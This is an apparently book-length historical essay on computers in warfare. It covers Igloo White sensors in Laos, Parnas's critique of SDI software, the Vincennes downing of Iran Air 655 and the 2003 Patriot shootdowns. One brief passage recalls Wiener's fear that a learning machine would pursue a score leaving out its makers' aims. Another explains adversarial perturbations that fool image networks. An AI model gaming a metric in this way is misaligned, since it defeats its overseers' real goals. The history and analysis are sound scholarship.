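Sensors played a smaller part in the bombing than the publicity suggested. Caine writes that they helped find 15 per cent of the trucks that aircraft attacked in the 1968–69 dry season, but contributed to 25 per cent of those destroyed or damaged. Pilots found many of the others by eye. The most effective weapon against trucks was the AC-130 gunship, a transport plane converted to carry heavy guns. Its crew mostly used the aircraft's own night cameras and detectors.

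### Countermeasures

The North Vietnamese soon found out about the sensors. They destroyed some and set off others by driving animals along the trail, and Nalty suggests they may also have played recordings of trucks. They also hung buckets of urine in the trees to fool sensors that detected people by smell. According to one of their generals, Dinh Duc Thieu, they believed they could tell when an aircraft was dropping sensors, because it dived at a shallower angle than a bomber and the objects seemed to fall more slowly than bombs.

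Other countermeasures worked against the aircraft. According to Nalty, convoys set out in the late afternoon, after the day bombers had left and before the gunships arrived, since the gunships needed darkness to hide them from anti-aircraft guns. Work crews built new roads around the places that the Air Force bombed each year, and trained vines and branches over the old ones. By January 1973 a truck could drive the length of the trail under cover, coming into the open only to cross streams.

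### How many trucks?

The Air Force claimed to have destroyed or damaged 6,000 trucks in the dry season of 1968–69, 10,000 in 1969–70 and 20,000 in 1970–71. These figures covered all its attacks on the trail, with or without sensors. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency discounted the pilots' claims by 75 per cent. The staff of a Senate subcommittee wrote in 1971 that the latest annual figure greatly exceeded the American embassy's estimate of the number of trucks in all of North Vietnam.

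Aerial photographs gave good reason to doubt crews' reports of destroyed trucks. For six weeks in the dry season of 1969–70, aircraft photographed the places on the road where crews had reported hitting trucks, early each morning. The photographs confirmed seven of 103 reported kills. The Air Force did not reduce its totals, reasoning that the North Vietnamese might have dragged the wrecks into the jungle or that the crews might have reported the wrong positions. Both explanations are plausible, but accepting them meant that photographs of an empty road could never be evidence against a claim.

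Commando Bolt was especially hard to judge. By mid-January 1970, nobody had been able to observe the results of 64 per cent of its fast-jet attacks. General Alton Slay later doubted that anyone could prove "that we killed a single truck" with the whole operation.

Eduard Mark, an Air Force historian, later defended the Air Force's claims about how many trucks it had destroyed in Laos. He found that the total roughly matched the number of trucks North Vietnam imported from its allies. Mark accepted that this did not prove the claims, but he thought it made them a reasonable basis for discussion. Air & Space Forces Magazine, which reports his argument, adds that the CIA's information was not always accurate either.

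Nalty's figures weaken this defence. North Vietnam acquired fewer than 6,000 trucks a year from 1968 to 1970, or fewer than 18,000 in all. This could fit the claims if many of the 36,000 trucks were only damaged and returned to service, perhaps to be hit and counted again. Orders rose sharply in 1971, and 80 per cent of the Soviet trucks arrived at least six weeks before North Vietnam invaded the South in March 1972. Nalty thinks it more likely that Hanoi was stocking up for the losses it expected in the invasion than replacing heavy losses it had already suffered.

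The invasion was a better test of Igloo White than the truck count. North Vietnamese tanks, trucks and artillery appeared in the South after a build-up that the sensors had largely missed. C. V. Sturdevant, an Air Force analyst, told his commander that the sensors were not at fault. The staff had put them along the roads they knew about, and much of the traffic had probably used others. A quiet screen at Nakhon Phanom could mean that the trail was empty or that traffic was using roads without sensors, and the officers had been too quick to assume that their coverage was adequate.

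Nalty concludes that the bombing made the war more expensive for North Vietnam without weakening its will to fight. North Vietnam's allies paid for the trucks, and more than two-thirds of the supplies that started down the trail reached the battlefield, according to Thomas Thayer, who had analysed the war for the Pentagon. Wiener had feared that a learning machine would pursue a score that left out what its makers wanted. The Air Force made a similar mistake without using such a machine, by counting trucks when its aim was to prevent an offensive.

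### "Automated fire control"

The results were still in dispute when the US Army began planning something much larger. In October 1969 General William Westmoreland, who had commanded American forces in Vietnam until 1968 and was now the Army's chief of staff, gave a speech to the Association of the United States Army, *Gen. Westmoreland on the Army of the Future*. He predicted that armies would use data links, computers and "automated fire control" to find, track and target the enemy almost instantly. He thought that "no more than 10 years should separate us from the automated battlefield", and that Americans would welcome replacing "wherever possible the man with the machine".

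"Fire control" usually means the calculations needed to aim a gun, which computers had done since the 1940s. Westmoreland may have meant only that, since he also said the system would help the commander make "sound and timely decisions". But he expected surveillance to be continuous and the first shot almost certain to kill, and he did not say who would decide whether a target was an enemy.

Senator William Proxmire of Wisconsin, a critic of military spending, objected in July 1970 that "the sensors cannot discriminate between soldiers and women and children", as quoted in the Oregon Daily Emerald (1972), a student newspaper. He feared that aircraft might wipe out whole villages by scattering explosives that killed anyone who came near. He also complained that most senators he had spoken to did not know the programme existed.

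Proxmire was right about the sensors. A seismic detector can help an analyst tell a truck from a person on foot, because a truck shakes the ground more, but a soldier's footsteps are much like a farmer's. His objection was strongest in South Vietnam, where civilians lived amid the fighting. On the trail in Laos, a convoy at night almost certainly belonged to the North Vietnamese army. But local labourers repaired the roads there, and Nalty writes only that Laotians loyal to their government had "presumably" fled the area.

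Senator Barry Goldwater of Arizona replied that the Armed Services Committee had not held hearings on the programme because it was too secret, and praised the equipment for helping American forces. In November 1970 a subcommittee of three senators, including Goldwater, held three days of closed hearings. Officers laid sensors on the table, and the devices beeped when they detected movement in the room. Goldwater said the technology might be one of the greatest advances in warfare since gunpowder.

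Major General John Deane, who testified about the sensors, addressed the question Proxmire had raised, saying he could recognise an enemy through a sensor only if he heard voices and could tell from the conversation whose side they were on. Otherwise, a commander had to consider where friendly forces were and use his judgement. Deane believed that the commanders he had known would not fire if they were in doubt. Relying on their judgement protected American troops better than it protected civilians, because a commander knew where his own soldiers were but often did not know where the villagers had gone.

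The senators also heard that when a signal did not lead to an attack, the staff now called it a "non targetable activation" instead of a false alarm. The subcommittee put the money appropriated for the electronic battlefield at $3.25 billion, almost twice the figure the chairman of the full committee had given Proxmire.

### The anti-war movement

Opponents of the war feared that machines would let it continue by reducing American deaths. President Richard Nixon was withdrawing troops, and the bombing of the trail was meant to protect the withdrawal. The article in the Oregon Daily Emerald described the electronic battlefield as a way to win a war while bringing the soldiers home. In an imaginary scene, Americans at a football match ordered a strike on a man whose footsteps they could hear by satellite. The article also described an imaginary automated weapon that could detect everything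 except a flag of surrender.

Nobody had built such a weapon, and the article mixed real equipment with predictions. But the political argument did not depend on full automation. Igloo White still needed hundreds of people in Thailand and many aircrews, yet it put far fewer Americans in danger than an invasion of Laos would have, which its defenders saw as its main virtue. Lownds's evidence about Khe Sanh shows why a commander would want the sensors, whatever he thought of the war.

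A Quaker research group called NARMIC toured the country with a slide show, *The Automated Air War*, which named companies that made the weapons. In 1972 protesters occupied the physics building at Columbia University, where several of the Jasons worked. They held the Jasons responsible for the system, even though none of these scientists had chosen a target.

### Weizenbaum on distance and responsibility

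Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist who had left Nazi Germany as a boy, made a broader version of this charge in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He argued that a bomber pilot who never sees the village below does not feel responsible for the children he burns, and that the Jasons had worked at a similar "psychological distance" from the people their ideas would kill. He concluded that scientists had a duty to imagine the results of their work and to refuse some of it.

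Computers made matters worse, in his view, because many programmers work on a large program over many years, and eventually nobody understands all of it. He wrote that officers in Vietnam who didn't know how their computers worked had in effect let them choose which hamlets to bomb. He argued that when no one had written the whole program or understood its answer, no one felt responsible for the result. He also described how the Pentagon's computers had turned true reports of the secret bombing of Cambodia into false ones, which senior officials then believed.

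Igloo White fits only part of this argument. Its officers understood the calculation, a simple one based on speed, distance and time, and they could reject the computer's estimate. Responsibility was still hard to assign, because the committee, the analyst, the two officers and the aircrew each made one decision and none of them saw the target. Samuel's principle did not resolve this difficulty, which has arisen again with the software that lists targets in Gaza.

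The microphones complicate Weizenbaum's point about distance. The Air Force played a Senate committee a recording of a work crew chopping down a tree to reach a sensor, followed by the crash and the screams as the tree fell on them. In another recording, a North Vietnamese sergeant told a soldier to fetch a sensor's parachute because he wanted the cloth for his girlfriend's dress. The listeners were far away but could hear their enemies as individuals, which a bomber crew in the Second World War could not, yet the bombing continued. Weizenbaum could reply that he meant emotional distance, but then better sensors would not reduce it.

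John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", attacked Weizenbaum's book in a 1976 review called *An Unreasonable Book*. He found it "moralistic and incoherent" and warned that "when moralizing is both vehement and vague, it invites authoritarian abuse". Weizenbaum had indeed given scientists no clear rule for deciding which military work to refuse. The sensors that guided cluster bombs in Laos also helped save the Marines at Khe Sanh, and an engineer who worked on them in 1967 could not have known which use would matter more. The Cambodia example also weakens Weizenbaum's case, because people had decided to falsify the reports and could have done it on paper. But McCarthy's criticism does not refute Weizenbaum's observation that officials believed the false reports partly because a computer had printed them.

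## Computer scientists against the Strategic Computing Initiative and missile defence, 1983 to 1987

In October 1983 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, finished a plan for computers that could see, understand speech, plan and reason. The plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), put the cost of the first five years at about $600 million. In March 1983 President Reagan had called for a defence against nuclear missiles, and this would depend on computers even more heavily. The computer scientists who opposed these projects, some of whom had long records of military work, argued that nobody could know before a war whether the software would work.

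### What DARPA wanted to build

DARPA illustrated the problem with a radar that had failed in a recent conflict. The radar followed aircraft automatically, and the enemy, who owned the same model, learned to approach in groups of four and scatter as they came over the horizon. The radar kept aiming at the middle of the group until it had lost all four. The fix was simple, but the crews could not change the program. Programmers at home had to reproduce the situation, write the fix and fly it to the front, which took several days.

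DARPA wanted computers that could cope with unexpected situations, and hoped to build them largely from expert systems, programs that store an expert's knowledge as a long list of if-then rules. Programmers could change the rules quickly, and the program could show its user which rules had led to its advice.

Three demonstrations would guide the research. One was a land vehicle that could drive itself 50 kilometres across country, at up to 60 kilometres an hour on some stretches, and identify targets when it arrived. DARPA estimated that navigation would take an expert system with about 6,500 rules, applied at 7,000 a second. Existing expert systems had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second. The vehicle's vision would need a computer small enough to fit on board and at least 250 times faster than the most powerful conventional machines of the day.

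The "pilot's associate" would talk with a fighter pilot, monitor the aircraft and take over routine chores. The third demonstration, a battle management system for an aircraft carrier and its escorts, would suggest what the enemy intended, simulate possible responses and explain which looked best. After the commander chose one, it would write and send out the operation plan. Today it would be called a decision-support system. According to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, DARPA often used progress on the three applications to steer the whole programme. It set speech recognition targets to suit them, such as recognising 500 words in a noisy place.

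None of the three was a weapon, but DARPA included weapons delivery among the missions an autonomous land vehicle could support. It wrote that instead of simple guided missiles or remotely piloted craft, "we might launch completely autonomous land, sea, and air vehicles" on reconnaissance and attack missions. It also reported that commanders were worried about how such systems would behave as peace turned into war, when the rules for opening fire can change quickly. Its extreme case was missile defence, where it thought the military would probably have to rely almost completely on automated systems, although the decisions would be very complex and hard to predict.

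### What came of it

DARPA spent over $1 billion on the programme between 1983 and 1993, according to the defence website War on the Rocks. Martin Marietta built the land vehicle, an eight-wheeled machine the size of a van, and tested it near Denver. In 1985 it followed a road for about a kilometre at walking pace. By 1987 it was several times faster on roads. Another team had also used a map and sensors to steer it across some 600 metres of rough ground at walking pace. Shadows on the road could confuse its vision system. DARPA dropped the vehicle by the end of the decade, when it was still far short of travelling 50 kilometres across country.

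Two teams of contractors built versions of the pilot's associate that worked in flight simulators, but no air force put one into an operational fighter. The Navy got the most practical result, an expert system at the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Hawaii. It helped staff find a replacement when a ship became unavailable, a job that had taken them hours. It chose among friendly ships whose condition the Navy already knew, so it did not have to deal with enemy deception. The programme did not produce the autonomous attack vehicles that DARPA had imagined.

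### Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility

Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) began in 1981 as an electronic mailing list on which researchers at Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto discussed the danger of nuclear war. It became a formal organisation in 1983. Its founders included Severo Ornstein, who had helped build the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet. DARPA had funded the Arpanet and much of American computer science, so members who criticised its new programme were criticising their field's main funder.

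Ornstein wrote the group's reply to DARPA with two colleagues from Xerox, the computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith and the anthropologist Lucy Suchman. Their essay, *Strategic Computing: An Assessment*, appeared in 1985 in the first issue of *Cybernetic*, a magazine from the American Society for Cybernetics. They agreed with DARPA that war was becoming faster and less predictable. But they argued that artificial intelligence would not solve this problem, because it too may act wrongly in situations its designers did not foresee, which war constantly produces. They therefore opposed using it for decisions where a mistake could be catastrophic, and feared that DARPA's promises would give officials false confidence.

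DARPA's own radar shows the difficulty. Suppose an expert system controls the radar and, after the first defeat, someone adds a rule to follow each aircraft when a group splits. The enemy then sends groups of cheap decoys that split repeatedly until the radar has more tracks than it can handle. Someone can add another rule, but only after seeing the trick. Expert systems might have shortened the repair from days to hours, which would have helped in a long war, but the first trick might decide the outcome of a nuclear war.

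DARPA could fairly have answered that people also misjudge unfamiliar situations. But a person can notice that something makes no sense and draw on knowledge that nobody had thought relevant, as Air Marshal Slemon did in 1960 when he asked where Khrushchev was.

The critics had reason to think officials were considering automatic decisions. At a Senate hearing in April 1984, DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, and Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, acknowledged that a defence against missiles in their first minutes of flight might have to act before anyone could consult the president.

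### The software for missile defence

Reagan had asked scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The programme that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), became widely known as Star Wars. The Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985*, written by a panel that advised SDI on computing, describes the physical problem of intercepting missiles. A missile is bright, fragile and easy to find while its engines burn, but they burn for only a few minutes. It then releases about ten warheads, and in future would probably release decoys with them. The warheads coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes. The atmosphere separates the light decoys from the heavy warheads, but by then the defenders may have only 40 seconds left.

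A missile defence would attack in several layers, with weapons in orbit and on the ground. If 1,000 missiles each released ten warheads and ten decoys, the software would have to track 20,000 objects, decide which were warheads, assign weapons to them and check which shots had worked.

David Parnas, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria in Canada, joined the panel in 1985 and resigned on 28 June that year. He told The New York Times (1985) that he had reached his conclusions after the panel's first meeting. He was an expert on making software reliable, had helped write the program for the Navy's A-7 attack aircraft and remained a Navy consultant. Unlike many technology workers who later refused military projects, he had no general objection to weapons work. He submitted eight short essays with his resignation and published them in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*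 (Parnas, 1985).

### Why Parnas would not trust it

Parnas began with the difference between software and older engineering. Continuous functions describe how a bridge behaves, so a small change in load produces a small change in strain. If a bridge holds ten tonnes, engineers can be confident that it will hold nine. A program moves between separate states, and one changed digit can send it down a different path. Engineers once tested simple switching devices in every state, but large programs have too many states for this. A program with only 100 independent yes-or-no conditions has about 10³⁰ combinations, and a computer testing a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years to test them all.

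According to Parnas, programmers still produce useful software because they work by trial and error, testing a program, giving it to users, and correcting the faults that appear. He argued that a missile defence would provide none of the conditions this method needs.

The makers of missile defence software would not know its requirements in advance. A program that aims weapons has to contain assumptions about its targets, such as their speed and how they appear to the sensors. The Soviet Union would choose those characteristics and could change some of them on the day of an attack.

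The developers could not test the finished system under realistic conditions either, because only a nuclear attack would create those conditions. Parnas knew of no large software system that had gone into service without extensive realistic tests. Even small changes to military aircraft software required ground tests and then flight tests, and faults still appeared in combat.

There would also be no time to repair the missile defence software while it was in use. Parnas recalled that the Navy flew programmers to ships by helicopter, and that trucks used in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls. A nuclear attack would be over before a programmer could find the fault, and would leave little time for anyone to intervene.

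The attack would also damage the system. Parnas had seen software keep working after losing equipment only when engineers could predict the likely failures from experience, failures were rare and independent, there was spare capacity, and a missed deadline did no lasting harm. None of these conditions would hold in a battle.

A layered missile defence depends heavily on its layers working independently. If each of three layers stops 90 per cent of the warheads that reach it, only ten of 10,000 get through. But if all three share tracking software, and a fault in it cuts each layer's success rate to 50 per cent, 1,250 get through.

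Parnas concluded that "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded". He said that he could not build the software, even with unlimited resources, and that he did not expect 20 years of research to change this. In a teaching module on the dispute, Bowyer (2002) describes him as arguing that the software was impossible in principle. But his premises support the narrower claim that a program written under these conditions might work in an attack, but no government would have good grounds for relying on it beforehand.

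He did not expect artificial intelligence to help. Builders of expert systems added a rule whenever they found a case the old rules did not cover. He thought this produced programs that nobody understood well or could predict. The method also relied on copying human experts, and he doubted that anyone could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight.

### A correct program and a wrong model

Some computer scientists hoped to replace testing with mathematical proof. A specification defines exactly what a program must do, and a proof shows that the program does it for every possible input, including inputs nobody has tried. Parnas replied that the proofs he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines. In 2009, Australian researchers proved the correctness of an operating system's core, which was about 8,700 lines long. Parnas also objected that nobody had a specification for missile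 defence that they could trust, which was a problem regardless of the program's length.

Brian Cantwell Smith argued in *The Limits of Correctness*, an essay for a 1985 conference on unintentional nuclear war, that a program proved correct can still fail in the world. A computer deals with the world through a model that leaves some things out, and the program's specification is written in terms of that model. A proof can show that the program matches the specification, but not that the model fits the world. Smith's example was the Thule radar, whose designers had left the moon out of their model.

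Suppose a specification for missile defence tells the system to fire at every rocket launched from Soviet territory that is not on a list of announced space launches. Programmers prove that the program does exactly this. Then a crewed rocket takes off a day late, when it is no longer on the list, and the system shoots it down. The proof is still valid, because the mistake is in the specification, which assumes that launches happen on schedule.

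Proofs are still useful because they remove errors that testing could miss. But people find most errors in a model by comparing it with real events, so Parnas's objections about testing and repair also apply to a program that has been proved correct.

### The Eastport panel's answer

The rest of the panel met for 17 days that summer under Danny Cohen of the University of Southern California. In December the panel, known as the Eastport Study Group, concluded that the computers and software for a missile defence could be built with technology achievable within several years. It also called battle management (the software and communications that coordinate the weapons) the "paramount strategic defense problem".

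The panel agreed with Parnas more than its conclusion suggests. It accepted that a full-scale test was impossible short of war, and that software was approaching fairly rigid limits of complexity and reliability. It criticised contractors who had designed sensors and weapons first and planned to add the software later, at less than five per cent of the total cost.

The panel's main disagreement was over how much the parts of the system had to depend on one another. It proposed many groups of satellites that could fight largely on their own, with only loose coordination between them. Two groups might sometimes shoot at the same warhead, but the panel estimated that tight coordination would improve performance by only about 20 per cent. Giving up that improvement would let engineers test one small group and infer how the whole system would behave.

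The panel compared this with the way the United States judged its own nuclear missiles, which it had never fired all at once. If a type of missile hits its target in 16 of 20 tests, about 800 of 1,000 should hit in a war, as long as one missile's failure does not make another fail. The panel added that engineers could run very large numbers of simulated battles and feed simulated data to the satellites already in orbit.

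The panel also lowered the standard by not expecting early versions to be nearly perfect. It thought the defence would be useful if Soviet planners could no longer be reasonably sure that an attack would succeed. This answers Parnas well if the aim is to create uncertainty, since a system that its owner does not fully trust may still deter an enemy. But it does not meet Reagan's aim, because a country that cannot trust its defence will keep its nuclear missiles.

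Parnas replied in a 1987 article that the satellite groups would not be independent. They would need one another's data to track warheads and pick out decoys, and debris from one group's shots could blind another group's sensors. Each group would also have to do nearly everything the whole system did, so its software would be just as hard to write. Another difficulty with the comparison is that a missile aimed at a fixed target will do much the same in war as in a test, while the satellites would face an enemy looking for weaknesses in their software. Because they would all run the same program, a decoy that fooled one group would probably fool the others.

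Supporters of SDI, among them Solomon Buchsbaum of Bell Laboratories, pointed to the American telephone network as a huge distributed system that worked very reliably. Unlike a missile defence, the network had no armed enemy and had grown through decades of use and repair. In January 1990, identical programs in AT&T's switching centres failed together. One centre restarted after a minor fault, and its messages set off an error in neighbouring centres, which restarted in turn and spread the error further. About half of the company's long-distance calls failed for nine hours, although each centre had worked well alone.

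The panel thought a purely defensive system might need less human control than nuclear missiles do, because its space weapons could not damage anything on the ground. But a mistaken shot at a satellite or a crewed rocket could still do great harm, especially in a crisis.

### Brooks and McCarthy

Frederick Brooks told a Senate subcommittee that he saw no reason why engineers could not build the software SDI required with existing methods, disputing Parnas's judgement that software engineering was inadequate to the task. Brooks's opinion carried weight because he had managed the development of IBM's main operating system in the 1960s, one of the largest software projects of its time, and had written frankly about what went wrong with it.

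Brooks and Parnas nevertheless agreed that no breakthrough in programming was coming. In his 1986 essay *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks argued that no single new technique would make programmers ten times more productive within a decade. He thought careful work with ordinary methods would be enough to build the missile defence software, while Parnas thought those methods depended on testing software under realistic conditions and repairing it. Brooks's experience with operating systems cannot settle the disagreement, because his customers used the system every day and reported its faults, whereas missile defence software would not get such use before an attack.

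John McCarthy, who had criticised Weizenbaum's book, also rejected the case against SDI. In a draft called *Computing for SDI* (1985), he wrote that no law of computer science prevented even the most complex programs from being verified. This is true, but Parnas's objection was that nobody knew what the program should be verified against. In another 1985 draft, McCarthy argued that programming errors had caused far fewer failures in the space programme than faulty hardware had, though he admitted that nobody seemed to have done the survey that would confirm this. He inferred that there was plenty of room to spend more time and money on software if SDI needed it. Spacecraft are also an easier case than missile defence, because engineers know the laws of motion in advance and can often send corrections during a flight.

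The United States never deployed the system Reagan had described, and these arguments were never tested in war. The ground-based interceptors it deployed later are meant to stop a small number of missiles. In 2025 President Donald Trump revived the plan for interceptors in orbit under the name Golden Dome.

### Johnson v. Weinberger

With CPSR's backing, Clifford Johnson, a computer manager at Stanford University, sued the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, over launch on warning. According to the transcript of the Ninth Circuit appeal hearing in *Johnson vs. Weinberger* (1985), he wanted the judges to declare the launch-on-warning capability unconstitutional. He argued that launching nuclear missiles on a computer's warning took away Congress's power to declare war.

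Johnson's claim depends on how much the president could add to the computer's warning, because a government lawyer could reply that the president, not a computer, would order the launch. The president could add very little in the three to seven minutes that Gates estimated he would have.

A district judge dismissed the suit in July 1984 because it raised political issues that courts were not competent to decide. Three appeal judges heard the case a year later. That November, the Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1985) reported that they had upheld the dismissal because they found no evidence that the government had officially adopted such a policy. Since the plans for nuclear war are secret, a private citizen could hardly have produced that evidence. Neither court ruled on whether a president could responsibly act on a computer's warning.

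### Programs that learn from data

The critics of the 1980s mainly criticised programs whose rules people had written by hand. Today, software that recognises targets usually learns from examples instead. Engineers give a neural network thousands of labelled pictures, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside it until its answers match the labels.

Learning programs overcome one of Parnas's objections, that experts cannot state everything they know as consistent rules. They have also achieved much of what DARPA wanted in 1983. Telephones now recognise far more words than DARPA's researchers hoped for, and in 2005 five driverless vehicles finished DARPA's 212-kilometre desert race.

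Wiener had pointed out that a machine cannot learn from a war that nobody has fought. A neural network can learn to separate warheads from decoys only if engineers have recordings of both, or simulations that resemble them, but an enemy can keep its best decoys hidden until the attack.

Parnas's mathematical explanation doesn't fit neural networks well, but part of his conclusion still applies to them. Most networks compute continuous functions, which he thought could contain no hidden surprises. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice could make a network misidentify it. This is possible because a continuous function can be so steep that a small change in input causes a large change in output. If a network multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by either 0.1 or -0.1 and adds the results, changing every pixel by 0.01 in whichever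 direction raises the total adds 10 to it. That may be enough to change the network's answer from "bus" to "tank".

Smith's argument applies almost unchanged to neural networks that recognise images. A network that scores 99 per cent has matched the labels on a set of test pictures, but people chose both the pictures and the labels according to their own model of the world. If every armed man in the pictures wears a uniform, the score doesn't show how the network would classify a farmer with a rifle. The Eastport panel's method of testing parts is also less convincing when thousands of drones carry copies of one network, because they are likely to make the same mistake when they encounter the same unfamiliar object.

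The objections about testing and repair are strongest for weapons that are rarely used, such as a system that waits decades for one nuclear attack. An army that uses a drone every week can record what happened, correct the software and send the drone out again, as programmers did for the radar in DARPA's example. But it may discover some errors only after the drone has killed the wrong people.

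## Automated air defence and the aircraft shot down in 1988 and 2003

While computer scientists argued over missile defence software that did not exist, the US Navy already had weapons at sea that could select and attack a target without further orders. These weapons caused little controversy, partly because they detected targets by easily measured properties and operated where civilians seldom go. The worst accidents involved two larger air defence systems, Aegis and Patriot, in airspace busy with airliners or friendly aircraft. In 1988 an American cruiser equipped with Aegis shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. In 2003 Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen in total.

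### Four early autonomous weapons

| Weapon | In service from | What it looks for | Where | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx gun | 1980 | A fast object closing on the ship | Within a few kilometres of the ship | As long as the crew leaves it in automatic mode |
| CAPTOR mine | About 1979 | The sound of a submarine | Around a fixed point on the seabed | Months |
| Anti-ship Tomahawk | Early 1980s | A ship's radar echo, or signals from its radar | A patch of sea up to about 450 km away | Minutes |
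| Harpy | 1990s | An air defence radar that is transmitting | Up to several hundred km away | Two hours or more |

The Phalanx will fire at anything that moves enough like a missile. In February 1991, the battleship *Missouri* launched chaff, reflective strips that create a false radar echo, to decoy an Iraqi missile. The Phalanx on a nearby frigate was in automatic mode, fired at the chaff and hit the *Missouri*. In a 1996 exercise, the Phalanx on a Japanese destroyer shot down the American plane that was towing its practice target. Both airmen ejected safely.

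The CAPTOR mine was a torpedo in a capsule on the seabed. Its electronics detected submarines by sound, filtered out surface ships and released the torpedo when a submarine came close enough. The Navy planned to lay these mines in the passages Soviet submarines would use to reach the Atlantic, so the choice of passage largely determined whose submarines they would hit.

The anti-ship Tomahawk had to search for its target because the ship would move during the missile's flight. A missile flying at 880 kilometres an hour needs half an hour to cover 450 kilometres. In that time a warship at 30 knots can travel 28 kilometres in any direction, so it could be anywhere in an area of about 2,500 square kilometres. The missile flew a search pattern over this area and attacked a ship that matched its settings, but a neutral ship might have sailed in since the launch. The Navy withdrew the missile in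 the 1990s without ever firing one in battle.

Israel's Harpy is a loitering munition, an expendable armed drone that circles an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. It searches for radar signals that match types stored in its memory, and if the radar switches off during the dive, it can climb and resume the search. Newer loitering munitions often carry cameras that let a person see the target, but the original Harpy had none, so its operator might not know whether the radar it attacked was in an empty field or beside a hospital.

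### Iran Air Flight 655

Aegis connects a warship's radar, computers and missiles. A crew can set it to fire automatically, but on 3 July 1988 people made every decision on the cruiser *Vincennes*. In the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared the data tapes from the ship's computers with what the crew remembered.

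The *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz, and had entered Iranian waters, when Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. Iran's air force shared the airport and had just moved F-14 fighters there. American intelligence had warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday. The crew also knew that a year earlier two Iraqi missiles had hit the American frigate *Stark* and killed 37 sailors.

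| | What the Aegis tapes recorded | What the crew believed or reported |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Rising throughout, to 13,500 feet | Falling, and 7,800 feet in the ship's later report |
| Speed | About 385 knots | 445 knots |
| Reply to the ship's identification signal | A code in Mode III, which civil and military aircraft both use | A code in Mode II, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14s |
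| Route | About 6 km from the centre of the airway, but well inside it | Off the line that airliners usually followed, and moving into position to attack |
| Type of aircraft | Unknown, because Aegis could not tell | F-14 |

The belief that the airliner was an F-14 probably began with a stray signal. Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment sends a coded radio signal to an aircraft, which replies automatically. A sailor marked the airliner on his console soon after take-off, but he also had to manually move the zone from which his IFF device accepted replies, and he left it over the airport for almost 90 seconds. Atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far, and Fogarty thought the device could have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The sailor announced an F-14, but the code he had seen never appeared again, and the main Aegis system did not record it.

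The error about altitude came later, in the last half-minute before the captain decided to fire. The large screens he and his senior officers watched did not show altitude, which appeared only on small readouts at the consoles. A petty officer had been calling out the aircraft's range and altitude correctly, but when the aircraft was about 28 kilometres away he began to report that it was descending. Fogarty suggested that he had confused the two figures, or had called out only the falling range, which others took for altitude. Navy medical specialists thought that stress had made him fit the data to the attack he expected, which they called "scenario fulfillment". The officer who passed the petty officer's report to the captain did not check it against the readout in front of him.

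The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* also describes how the crew read the right figures for the wrong aircraft. The *Vincennes* had first labelled the airliner 4474, while another frigate, the *Sides*, had labelled it 4131. The computers kept 4131 for the airliner and later reused 4474 for a US Navy jet. When the captain, Will Rogers, asked about 4474, he heard that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet.

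Fogarty had ruled out such a mix-up because no two aircraft had shared the number 4131, but that does not settle what happened to 4474. His own timeline supports the later account. A minute or two before the launch, someone on the *Vincennes* briefly selected 4474, and the system showed an aircraft some 200 kilometres away flying at 448 knots. This would explain the speed in the ship's report, whereas a confusion of range and altitude cannot.

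The captain of the *Sides*, which had older equipment, correctly judged that the aircraft was civilian because it was climbing steadily and gave off no fighter's radar signals. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, he kept this to himself because he assumed that Aegis gave the *Vincennes* a better picture. On the *Vincennes*, one officer said that it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers acknowledged him. But the aircraft had not answered repeated radio warnings, and Rogers was also directing the fight with the gunboats.

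Rogers had known of the possible threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds when he decided to fire. He had planned to engage at 37 kilometres but waited until the aircraft was about half that distance away, because he had detected no radar signals from it. The ship fired two missiles at 6:54:22 GMT, and they hit the airliner 21 seconds later.

Fogarty wrote that if Rogers had used the computer system as his only source of information, he "might not have engaged". His superiors disagreed about how much the false report of a descent had mattered. General George Crist thought it might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have decided the outcome, because Rogers would have had to treat any unidentified aircraft on that course as hostile. American ships in the Gulf had instructions to label every aircraft from Iran "unknown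 assumed enemy". If Crowe was right, Rogers might still have fired even if a clearer display had shown him that the airliner was climbing.

The investigation found no American at fault and held Iran partly responsible for letting an airliner fly towards a battle. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without admitting liability.

### The Tornado and the F/A-18

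Patriot is a land-based system that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. In semi-automatic mode, an operator has to authorise each shot. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by a US Army psychologist who had worked with the system for more than 35 years, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s defence against nuclear missiles. Safeguard was meant to fight at the edge of space, where no friendly pilot would be flying. The Army told crews not to use the automatic mode when Patriot entered service in 1984, but changed its mind after using it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991.

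In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains how a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The computer compared each object's path, and whether it answered the IFF signal, with a set of criteria. These criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The Tornado's path met them as it began to descend towards its base.

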